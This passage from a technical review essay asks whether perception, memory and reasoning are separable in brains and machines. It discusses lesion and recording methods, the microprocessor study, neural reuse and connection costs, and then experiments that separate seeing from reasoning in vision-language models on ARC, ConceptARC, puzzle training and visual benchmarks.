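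That consistency makes it more likely that the brain uses the rotation. The monkeys identified familiar faces more accurately than unfamiliar ones, but the experiment doesn't show that the rotation was the reason. To show that, researchers would have to prevent the rotation while leaving the first response intact, then test whether the monkeys still identified familiar faces more accurately.

Silencing an area is a cruder test, and its results are often puzzling. Meshulam and colleagues point to several studies in which silencing areas that carried decision signals changed the animals' behavior little. Those areas may only have received copies of a decision made elsewhere, or other areas may have been able to do the same job, as seems to happen after small lesions in the language network.

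Even a clear deficit can be hard to interpret. Silencing the perirhinal patch changed the strength of responses in AM, where no drug had been injected. If the monkeys had then failed to recognise a face, the cause could have been the loss of the perirhinal patch itself or the resulting change in AM.

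## How far evidence about brains can guide the design of machines

In mice and monkeys, memories and expectations reach parts of the brain that anatomists class as visual. It is tempting to conclude that a capable machine must also mix perception with memory and reasoning. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Brains integrate perception, memory and reasoning, so that each affects how the others work from moment to moment.
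2. They do so because their tasks require it, and not because of something peculiar to brains, such as slow neurons or their evolutionary history.
3. Machines have to do the same tasks.
4. No less integrated design could do those tasks as well.

An engineer who prefers separate parts can use patients like H.M. to make the same argument for separation instead of integration, but with the same weaknesses.

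### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

The first premise relies on methods that are hard to check, because nobody knows the brain's true design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a processor whose design engineers know completely. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the units that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold a few numbers, and the unit that adds them. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours.

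In a 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor of a simulated microprocessor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether three video games could still draw their first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 were essential to two games and 186 to only one. No transistor is specialised for any game, and those 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, but a neuroscientist might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" because jamming them stopped only that game.

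The recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five examples Jonas and Kording give have no direct role in setting that brightness. They also used a method called Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region of the chip helps to predict activity in another. The method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

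These methods can therefore make a system look more specialised or more integrated than it is. Losing a brain area may impair memory even if that area is not specialised for memory, just as those transistors were not specialised for Donkey Kong. Similarly, an expectation decoded from visual cortex may have little to do with seeing, just as the transistors had little to do with brightness.

However, Jonas and Kording wanted the kind of understanding that electrical engineering students have, and finding out whether two abilities depend on separate parts is easier. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty video all have damaged video cards. The tale rightly presents this as falling short of understanding, but the neuropsychologist has still identified a part that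 an owner could replace without touching the rest.

Her method works because displaying video is the job of one part, whereas playing Donkey Kong is not. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy like a chip's. Perception, memory and reasoning may be like playing Donkey Kong, in that none of them is the job of a single part.

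### Neural reuse

The psychologist Michael Anderson's theory of the brain resembles the chip in this respect. *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010) argues that circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose commonly acquire others, often without losing the first. *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability* distinguishes a circuit's "working", the low-level operation it always performs, from its "uses", the many abilities it contributes to. For example, it attributes the link between people's awareness of their own fingers and their mathematical ability to a circuit that serves both. Programmers similarly reuse components from old programs in new ones.

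*Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* describes an experiment in which sighted people wore blindfolds during five days of intensive braille training. By the end, their visual cortex was contributing to their sense of touch. In people blind from birth, the same region responds to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of mathematical problems. These cases show that a visual area can do other work, but they are weaker evidence of how much reuse occurs in an ordinary brain, because blindness and blindfolding are unusual conditions. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), a commentary on Anderson's paper, suggests that the examples may be separate phenomena and not the result of one fundamental principle.

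If Anderson is right, evidence from lesions and evidence from recordings could seem to contradict each other even when both are accurate. For example, a hypothetical brain could have three parts that each contribute to two abilities.

| Part | Perception | Memory | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares items | needed | needed | not needed |
| Holds items | not needed | needed | needed |
| Combines items | needed | not needed | needed |

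The brain in this example has three distinct parts, each used in two of the three abilities, so none is only for perception, memory or reasoning. Damage to the part that holds items ruins memory but spares perception, while damage to the part that combines them does the reverse. This is a double dissociation, and the other two pairs of abilities have one as well. A neuropsychologist might wrongly conclude from these dissociations that each ability has its own part. A colleague who recorded the brain's activity would see the overlap between abilities, and might wrongly conclude that the brain has no real divisions.

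Reuse is therefore compatible with modules, unless each module serves only one ability. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes theories in which the brain has independent modules for processing sensory input, holding information and making decisions, and reuses them in different tasks.

### The cost of connections

The second premise is that integration comes from the tasks and not from biology. One obvious biological constraint is that a brain has to grow, maintain and power its connections, and long ones cause delays. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested how this constraint affects a network's structure.

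The researchers simulated the evolution of small networks, each with at most 23 nodes. Each network received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to report whether a target pattern was present on both sides. Each run began with random networks, and the better ones left more offspring, with random mutations, for 25,000 generations. In half of the runs, selection favoured only accuracy, while in the other half it also favoured shorter connections, although this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

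Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a standard score, *Q*. In simplified form,

*Q* = share of connections inside modules − share expected by chance.

The median *Q* was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. In a network that divides into two equal halves, where chance would put 50% of the connections within the halves, these scores would mean that 92% and 68% of the connections were within them. The networks put the left and right pixels in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it.

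Penalizing connections also raised median accuracy from 98% to 100%, perhaps because the networks had fewer connections to adjust. When the researchers changed the question to whether there was a target on *either* side, networks that had evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Throughout the range, they found networks that performed the task perfectly, including many that were not modular. Having a task that could be split in two was therefore not enough to make networks modular. The connection cost also raised modularity on a task that required information from all eight pixels, though by less. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that hierarchy also did not evolve without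 a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical.

The resources that wiring uses are therefore a reason to expect brains to be modular, so their integration is harder to dismiss as a by-product of biology. The visual system has a great many feedback connections despite the resources they use, so they presumably do something valuable. This is probably the best argument for the second premise. The result also affects how to interpret machines, because a network trained without a penalty on connections may end up highly interconnected even when its task divides cleanly. Its interconnection would then be weak evidence that the task requires integration.

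It is uncertain how far this applies to large networks that learn by adjusting their weights gradually. Clune and colleagues mention a 1992 simulation in which a learning network also became more modular when it had to keep its connections short, but a later researcher did not get that result with other learning methods. Salatiello cites more recent networks in which a preference for short connections did produce modules.

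### Faces and objects

A network can also develop specialized parts when training does not penalize connections. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether the brain processes faces and objects separately because of an evolutionary accident or because it works better. According to *A tale of two lexica*, they trained two networks with the same architecture, one on faces and one on objects. Each network did worse on the other's task than the network trained for it, which suggests that the two tasks need different visual features.

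MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that a single network trained to recognize both faces and objects developed separate processing for each. The early stages remained general, and the final stages had components dedicated to faces, as in the brain. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers. She concludes that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is the best solution to the problem.

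This is good evidence that a task can favour separation regardless of the hardware. But recognising faces and recognising objects are both perception, and neither depends on the other's result. Reasoning about the coffee chart does depend on the heights of the bars, and the question determines which bars matter. So the face network gives little reason to expect recognition and reasoning to separate in the same way.

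Specialised responses alone are also not enough to infer a specialised system. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights of AlexNet, an image-classification network. They found units that responded selectively to faces even though the shuffled network had learned nothing.

### Constraints that machines don't share

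Some of the brain's integration may come from constraints that most machines don't have. For example, people have to remember one glance at an object while making the next, but the shape-matching network VGGT received both images in a pair at once.

Feedback in the brain may partly be a way of learning. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory called predictive coding, in which later brain areas send earlier ones a prediction of the earlier areas' activity, and the earlier areas send back the error. The error quickly corrects the brain's current interpretation and slowly adjusts its connections to improve future predictions. Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to the final error. Many neuroscientists consider this method implausible in a brain. If some of the brain's feedback exists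 to deliver teaching signals, an artificial network already gets that benefit during training and may not need the feedback afterwards.

The brain's organization also reflects its evolutionary history. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for a reading area to have evolved, so reading has to use an area that already does something else. *From Action to Cognition* reports that people who cannot read respond to faces about equally in both hemispheres. As people learn to read, reading encroaches on the face-sensitive areas of the left hemisphere, and responses to faces become stronger in the right. Reading and face recognition share an area because the brain had no room for a new part, whereas an engineer could add one to a machine.

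Other constraints do apply to machines. Computer chips have physical wires, and Clune and colleagues report that another group found the same effect of connection costs when optimising chip designs. The third premise is therefore true of some machines and tasks but not all. Compared with a program that receives a complete chart and a question about it, a household robot that moves its camera around a room has more in common with an animal.

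The fourth premise has the least support. A brain shows that one design works, but evidence from brains alone cannot rule out a design that no animal has. The small task that Clune and colleagues studied had perfect solutions with very different structures.

### Two proposals for brain-inspired AI

Salatiello and Rao's group both think AI developers should learn from the brain, but they appear to draw opposite lessons.

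Salatiello argues that modularity is fundamental to both natural and artificial intelligence. Part of the argument rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Salatiello infers that developers should build specialised modules for particular problems. But that average includes problems with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, so a single general method may do well on most of them.

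Salatiello also points to the brain's efficiency. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, while a 20-watt brain uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in 18 years. That is roughly a 400-fold difference, but brains and GPT-3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that modularity is the reason. Salatiello concedes that modular networks often fail to specialise when they are trained without information about how the task divides. The review also considers the objection that AI has advanced mainly through larger models and more data, not through hand-crafted designs. Salatiello replies that this approach is expensive and that data are running out. Those are reasons to look for alternatives, but they aren't evidence that modular design is the right one.

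Rao and colleagues argue that foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, lack three features of the brain. The first is a tight connection between predicting the world and acting in it. A language model can produce the sentence "This avocado is soft" without ever having pressed an avocado. As evidence that the brain has this connection, they cite recordings in which almost all of the mouse cortex reflected upcoming movements. In their theory, these signals let sensory areas predict the consequences of a movement, but the recordings don't establish that the areas use them this way. The second feature is compositional structure, the ability to break a task such as going to the grocery store into reusable parts. The third is episodic memory, a lasting record of particular events.

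Despite the emphasis on integration, Rao and colleagues call their design "modular". It has a world model that predicts what will happen, separate networks that choose actions, and a separate memory for important events. They criticise language models for using the same network to predict inputs and produce actions. They say that separating these functions in an earlier model made it easier to transfer what the model had learned about the world to new tasks.

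Both proposals call for distinct parts, but they disagree mainly about how those parts should communicate. In Salatiello's proposal, modules typically work largely on their own and exchange information only when needed. In Rao and colleagues' design, the networks that predict and the networks that act continually send each other their results, at several levels. One version of the design also passes "compact summaries" of the world model's state to an ordinary language model. Like a caption, these summaries could leave out a detail needed to answer a later question.

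Neither paper shows that a capable machine needs the design it proposes. Rao and colleagues cite tests in which language models were bad at making long plans, but those results don't show that later models would need a brain-like architecture to do better.

### When a brain finding is worth testing in a machine

A finding about the brain is a useful hypothesis for machine design if experimenters have intervened to show that the brain uses the connection in question, the connection's benefit does not depend on a constraint that the machine lacks, and an engineer can translate the finding into a change in what one part of the machine passes to another. For example, an engineer could send the early stages of a vision system information about what to look for, whereas "the brain is integrated" is too vague to implement.

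Researchers have already borrowed from the brain in a more limited way. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to predict the responses of particular areas of the human brain. The network trained to predict the fusiform face area's responses identified faces better than a network trained on a visual task. This suggests that the area computes features worth copying, but not that a machine needs a separate area for faces.

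On integration, a good candidate is the finding by Parto-Dezfouli and colleagues that prefrontal signals strengthen visual information in area V4 during working memory. It only partly meets the first condition, because it is unclear whether the monkeys needed this boost to see. Machines might also benefit from such signals, because an interface with limited capacity should carry what the current task requires. In the vision-language model that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder never receives the question, so an engineer could send it there.

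If that explanation is right, the gain should be largest when the encoder passes on only a few vectors and the question is about a small detail. It should disappear when the encoder passes on enough to answer any question. A higher average score alone would not confirm the explanation, because the extra connections might help for some other reason.

To test it, researchers could train two systems with the same data, number of weights and computing power. One system's encoder would receive the real question and the other's would receive a question about a different image, while both language models would receive the real question. After training, the researchers could give the first system's encoder the wrong question and see whether the system's answers got worse in the cases where the explanation predicts a benefit. If they did, and the first system had outperformed the second in those cases,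 the connection would be helping the machine in the way it is supposed to help the brain. If the two systems did equally well however few vectors the encoder passed on, engineers would have no reason to copy the feedback in that machine, though it could still be essential to a monkey.

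## Experiments that separate seeing from reasoning in vision-language models

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI models did badly on these puzzles, which people found easy. A model that misreads the grids will get the puzzle wrong however well it reasons, but many researchers took the poor results as a sign that machines reason badly.

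Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to tell the two explanations apart with a two-stage pipeline. First, a vision-language model describes each image in words. It receives only one image at a time, so its descriptions can't hint at the rule that connects the images. Then a model receives all the images and their descriptions and solves the puzzle.

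The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In ACRE, the model sees six pictures showing whether a board lights up when various objects are present, then predicts whether it will light up with a different set of objects. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees some drawings that share a property and others that lack it, then classifies new drawings. The same model did both the perception and reasoning stages.

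| Puzzles | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, Wang and colleagues also gave LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, image descriptions written by GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 then scored 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% GPT-4o scored working directly from the images. With good descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires. This is the study's best evidence that perception was the main obstacle, though only for puzzles simple enough for a weak model to reason through.

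The other gains are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute them entirely to better perception, but GPT-4o wrote the descriptions that helped it, so it must already have been able to perceive what it had been missing. By the data-processing inequality, the descriptions added no information about the images. Describing the images one at a time may have helped GPT-4o extract more information from each. It may also have extracted the right information all along but been unable to reason with it until it was in words.

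The model could still see the images in the second stage, so that stage was not pure reasoning either. The prompts for the first stage also told the describer to look for the things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. Chalmers and colleagues would have objected that by choosing those categories, the experimenters had solved part of the puzzle for the model.

### Which errors count as perception errors

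Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for a sample of puzzles and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception. In the runs without descriptions, their counts add up to 103 perception errors out of 120. They classified each error by the earliest step that went wrong, so misreading a grid counted as a perception error even if the model would have failed to find the rule anyway.

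This happened often. In the Mini-ARC sample, adding descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so only seven more puzzles were solved. On Bongard-LOGO, perception errors fell by 19 and reasoning errors rose by 8. The 80% is therefore the share of failures in which perception went wrong first, and better perception alone would have fixed a smaller share.

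### The same puzzles as numbers and as pictures

An ARC grid can be written exactly as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour. Replacing the image with this text allows a cleaner experiment. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) did this with three leading models of 2025, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles that are easier than ARC's and rely on simple concepts such as "inside and outside".

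| Model | Numbers | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People who saw the puzzles as images solved 73% of them. The last column gives the models' results when they could write Python programs to analyse the image, which helped o3 far more than the others.

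Grid accuracy alone doesn't show that these models could reason about as well as people but could hardly see, because a correct answer required every square of the output grid to be right. The models often got even the size of the grid wrong. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words and judged the rules by hand. Working from images with Python, Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. For o3 the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%. The models had often seen enough to find the rule but could not apply it accurately to the test grid.

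The scores on the number tables, by contrast, overstated how often the models found the intended rule. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

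The colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the picture puts red before green. So even a complete text version of an image can introduce patterns that the image doesn't have, and a model that receives it is solving a slightly different puzzle. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models are overfitted to this encoding of ARC puzzles and do worse when it changes, so some of the advantage of text may come from practice with the encoding.

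Newer models have caught up with people on the number tables. ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard kept by the benchmark's organisers, lists November 2026 scores of 98.5% on the original ARC for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, the three scored between 93.8% and 95.8%. These scores are strong evidence about reasoning but weak evidence about sight because, as Beger and colleagues point out, nearly all ARC evaluations use the number tables.

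The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and scores also depend on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model itself, scored about three times as high when the software around it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old material to save space. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software that lets a model carry its own notes forward. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this required a special set-up. Wang and colleagues warned against mistaking failures of perception for failures of reasoning, and someone interpreting a low score on ARC-AGI-3 could make the same mistake with failures of memory.

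### Why training favours reasoning

Wu and colleagues investigated why ordinary post-training does so little to improve a model's perception. In their graph-colouring puzzles, the picture shows seven to nine dots, some joined by lines, and the model has to colour the dots with as few colours as possible so that no two joined dots share a colour. The complete description lists which dots are joined. In Sudoku, the picture is a partly filled grid of handwritten digits, and the description is the same grid in text.

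Two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B, were trained to write out a description of each puzzle and then solve it. The perception score is the share of descriptions that are exactly right. The reasoning score is the share of puzzles the model solves when given the correct description (oracle perception), and the end-to-end score is the share it solves from its own description. The reasoning score uses correct descriptions because a model whose answers were checked against its own descriptions could raise its score by misreading hard puzzles as easy ones.

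Both models began with scores near zero. After supervised fine-tuning on Sudoku, Qwen's reasoning score rose by 43.6 percentage points and its perception score by 9.8. InternVL's reasoning score rose by 44.8 points and its perception score by only 0.2.

The reason is mostly that the description makes up only about 2% of the tokens in the example answers. When Qwen learned graph colouring, it accounted for 1.3% of the total error that training was trying to reduce. Wu and colleagues corrected this by averaging the two parts separately:

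loss = λ × (average error on the description) + (1 − λ) × (average error on the reasoning).

With λ = 0.5, both averages count equally, however short the description is. Extra weight on the description slows how quickly the model learns to reason, so a moderate increase gave the best end-to-end scores. The researchers also tried NGDiff, which adjusts the weight during training so that the description and the reasoning influence the model equally. The table gives end-to-end scores.

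| Training | Qwen, graphs | InternVL, graphs | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, standard | 9.8% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning, best fixed λ | 21.0% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuning, NGDiff | 25.0% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 19.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 18.8% | 20.6% | 50.6% | 40.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, perception reward added | 22.4% | 22.6% | 56.6% | 38.6% |

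Reinforcement learning also favoured reasoning, but the cause was different. When Wu and colleagues gave the description more weight, as they had in fine-tuning, Qwen got worse. With half the weight on the description, it scored 2.2% for perception on graph colouring, compared with 22.6% after standard training.

Standard reinforcement learning rewards the model only for a correct final answer, and every token shares that reward, so a perfect description earns nothing if the reasoning then fails. The reward's correlation with correct reasoning was between 0.65 and 1.00, depending on the model and the puzzle, while its correlation with a correct description was between 0.34 and 0.43. Giving the description more weight therefore amplified a reward that was only weakly related to whether the description was correct.

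What helped was to reward the description directly:

reward = α × (1 if the description is right) + (1 − α) × (1 if the answer is right).

With the best α, end-to-end scores rose in three of the four cases and fell slightly in the fourth. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because reinforcement learning varies from run to run. Five runs on Sudoku averaged 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0, which makes the improvement over 50.6% fairly convincing. InternVL's 2-point gain on graphs came from a single run and is much less convincing.

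Outside such puzzles there is usually no correct description to compare with, so Wu and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, write a substitute and rewarded Qwen for matching it. On graph colouring this raised the end-to-end score to 21.0%, most of the way to the 22.4% reached with the correct descriptions. They also tested a reward that takes less compute, a standard image-and-text model's score for the similarity between picture and description. On graphs this score was almost unrelated to accuracy, probably because it couldn't detect a single missing line.

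For ordinary images, a larger model judged whether each description was accurate and sufficient for the question. The gains on three benchmarks were small, at most 1.3 points, compared with up to 3.3 points for NGDiff.

### Why the scores don't multiply

After standard reinforcement learning on graph colouring, Qwen's perception score was 22.6% and its reasoning score 31.0%. If solving a puzzle required an exact description and then correct reasoning, and success at one made success at the other no more likely, the end-to-end score would be

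0.226 × 0.310 ≈ 0.070,

or about 7%. Qwen actually scored 18.8%. One might take this as evidence that perception and reasoning depend on a shared mechanism in the network, which works well on some puzzles and badly on others.

A simpler explanation is that some puzzles are easier both to transcribe and to solve. A graph with few lines, for example, is easier to transcribe and to colour. Suppose that 20% of the puzzles are easy, and that Qwen transcribes 95% of these correctly and can solve 95% of them from a correct description. For the other 80%, the figures might be 4.5% and 15%.

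| | Share of puzzles | Perception | Reasoning | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 95% | 95% | 90.25% |
| Hard | 80% | 4.5% | 15% | 0.675% |
| All | 100% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

In this example, perception and reasoning are independent within each group, yet the overall figures almost exactly match Qwen's. But the example needs a very sharp divide between easy and hard puzzles, which is perhaps unrealistic for graphs of seven to nine dots. Shared difficulty may therefore not be the whole explanation.

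The calculation also wrongly assumes that only an exact description can lead to a correct answer. In the run that gave the description half the weight, Qwen described only 2.2% of the graphs exactly but solved 13.2% of the puzzles, so most of its correct answers must have followed a faulty description. If the description omits a line between two dots, the model may happen to give them different colours anyway. The model could also see the picture while reasoning, and may have used it to compensate for a mistake in its description.

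For these reasons, an end-to-end score above the product is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Comparing puzzles with the same number of lines would remove much of the shared difficulty, and hiding the picture during the reasoning would show how much the model relies on a second look. If the score still exceeded the product after both changes, a shared mechanism would be more plausible.

The same three scores help show which ability limits the model more. Perfect descriptions would raise Qwen's end-to-end score from 18.8% to 31.0%. Perfect reasoning from its own descriptions would raise it to at least about 22.6%, and higher if some of the faulty descriptions were good enough to solve the puzzle. Perception was therefore probably the greater limit, but calling it "the bottleneck" would understate the reasoning problem, because Qwen still failed on 69% of the puzzles when it had a correct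 description.

### Training perception first

Wu and colleagues trained seeing and reasoning at once and adjusted the balance between them. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, another group trained them one after the other, using reinforcement learning in all three stages. The first stage used questions about details in photographs, the second used mathematics problems in text, and the third used problems that require both sight and reasoning, such as geometry diagrams.

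A language model wrote the perception questions from detailed captions, and the researchers kept a question only if a vision-language model answered it wrongly from the photograph but correctly from the caption. They could then presume that the model was capable of the necessary reasoning and was failing at perception. This is a limited version of oracle perception, since a caption only has to contain enough information to answer one question.

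The comparison run mixed all the data together and used the same total number of training steps. On eight benchmarks of visual mathematics and perception, staged training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score from 62.2% to 65.8%, while mixed training raised it to 64.7%. For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, staged training raised the average from 56.7% to 59.8%, and mixed training raised it to 58.3%.

The comparison may not have been entirely fair. The paper describes the image encoder as trained in the staged runs but frozen in the merged ones, which would give staged training an extra way to improve perception. However, the merged scores in the main comparison are identical to those in an appendix for merged training with a trainable encoder. When the encoder was treated the same way in both methods, also in the appendix, staged training still scored 0.6 to 1.8 points higher on six benchmarks.

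In those comparisons, staged training of Qwen3-VL-8B worked at least as well with the image encoder frozen throughout (68.6%) as with it trained throughout (68.4%). Perception training therefore did not need to change the part of the model that processes the image. Perception and reasoning can be trained in separate stages even though much of the training for both changes the same language model.

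The order of the stages mattered more than the staging itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 59.8% when perception came first, then text, then visual reasoning. Swapping the first two stages made almost no difference (59.6%). Reversing the order reduced the average to 55.9%, below the original model's score. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B lost only about one point from the reversal.

The researchers conclude that a model should learn perception before visual reasoning. But visual reasoning came last in both successful orders, and they did not test it in the middle. Those orders may have succeeded because training ended with the kind of problem most like the tests. That can't be the only factor, though, because the reversed order ended with perception training and still lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on perception benchmarks from 76.3% to 74.2%.

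It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from dividing the training by ability. On a different set of seven benchmarks, sorting the merged data from easy to hard raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 58.6% to 60.4%, almost as much as separating the abilities did (60.5%). Doing both raised it to 63.0%, so the two methods seem to help in different ways.

### One network in two roles

A perception stage can pass on images instead of text. In *Perceive-to-Reason* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model draws boxes around the parts of an image that matter for a question, then answers the question using the marked image and enlarged crops of those parts. The perception stage receives the question first, so it can select details based on what is asked.

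Researchers tested Qwen3-VL-4B on V-Star, a set of questions about small details in large images. It scored 81.7% working normally and 90.6% when they supplied the correct boxes around the evidence. They took the difference as a sign that the model could not find the evidence. Yet the same model, without further training, scored 89.0% when told to draw its own boxes first, so it could mostly find the evidence but failed to do so unprompted. An experiment that supplies correct perception can't show whether a model lacks an ability or has it and doesn't use it.

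Li and colleagues then trained one copy of the model only to draw boxes and another only to answer. They could combine these copies in any way, which let them replace one part of the system and leave the other unchanged. The scores are averages over three benchmarks that test fine visual detail.

| Draws the boxes | Answers the question | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 80.4% |
| Trained to draw boxes | Original | 82.4% |
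| Original | Trained to answer | 82.7% |
| Trained to draw boxes | Trained to answer | 84.8% |
| Trained in both roles | Trained in both roles | 85.2% |

The separate gains of 2.0 and 2.3 points add up almost exactly to the gain from combining the two specialists, as expected if they do different jobs. But training for one role also improved the other. When the copy trained to draw boxes also answered the questions, the average rose from 82.4% to 83.5%. The roles can be trained and replaced independently, but they use some of the same skills. In Wu and colleagues' puzzles, more emphasis on perception made reasoning worse, so whether the two abilities help or hinder each other depends on the task and the training.

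Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, reward perception without needing a correct description to compare against. Their vision-language model describes the image in marked passages, and a separate language model tries to answer the question from those passages alone, without the image. If the language model answers correctly, the vision-language model earns a perception reward. When the vision-language model's final answer is wrong, training penalises the passages less if they were enough to answer the question and more if they were not.

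Removing the perception reward and the adjusted penalties lowered the V-Star score from 86.6% to 79.7% but barely changed scores on benchmarks that mainly test reasoning. The text-only reader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 86% of 979 examples. But it checks only whether the passages are sufficient, so a passage that stated the answer would pass. The reward can therefore lead a model to do some of its reasoning in the part labelled as perception.

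### Pictures that resist description

A tangle of crossing lines is much harder to describe in text than a Sudoku grid. Suppose the question is which of five starting points leads to a certain endpoint. A description of where each line ends already includes the answer. A list of the coordinates of every point on every line doesn't state the answer, but it turns a task that people do by eye into a long calculation. A model might be able to follow the lines but fail at the calculation, or do the calculation but fail to follow the lines.

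Oracle perception has no clear meaning here, because there is no agreed point at which seeing the lines ends and reasoning about them begins. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that patterns such as mazes are hard to put into words, but reply that a model reasoning step by step must still extract particular facts, such as whether a slope is positive. That is true of many questions about charts, but extracting the relevant fact from a maze amounts to solving it.

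In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from tasks of this kind. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports the first results, from January 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2%, while people scored close to 100% on most of the 22 task types. No model scored above 20.5% at counting blocks in a three-dimensional pile. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% at following lines through intersections, while most other models scored zero.

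Such a large difference between two leading models on a single task suggests that most of the models hadn't learned to do it, not that vision-language models can't. All of these models are several releases old, so their scores don't show what GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 can do. The training methods described above are at best a partial remedy. Li and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on BabyVision only from 13.7% to 15.2%, although it had added 11.5 points on V-Star, where the difficulty is finding the right place to look.

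More recent models still make many mistakes with specialised charts. On Chartography, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI that covers graphics such as survival curves and contour maps, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.6%, up from 45.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Answering these questions requires reading the chart, knowing the conventions of the field and reasoning in several steps, so errors could come from any of the three. For a chart drawn from a known data table, researchers could find out which by giving the model the table.

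## Separating stored knowledge from reasoning in language models

An ordinary language model uses the same weights to store knowledge of a field's conventions and to reason with it. Some researchers have looked for a division between the two inside existing networks, while others build networks that store facts in a separate place.

### Removing the weights that few texts use

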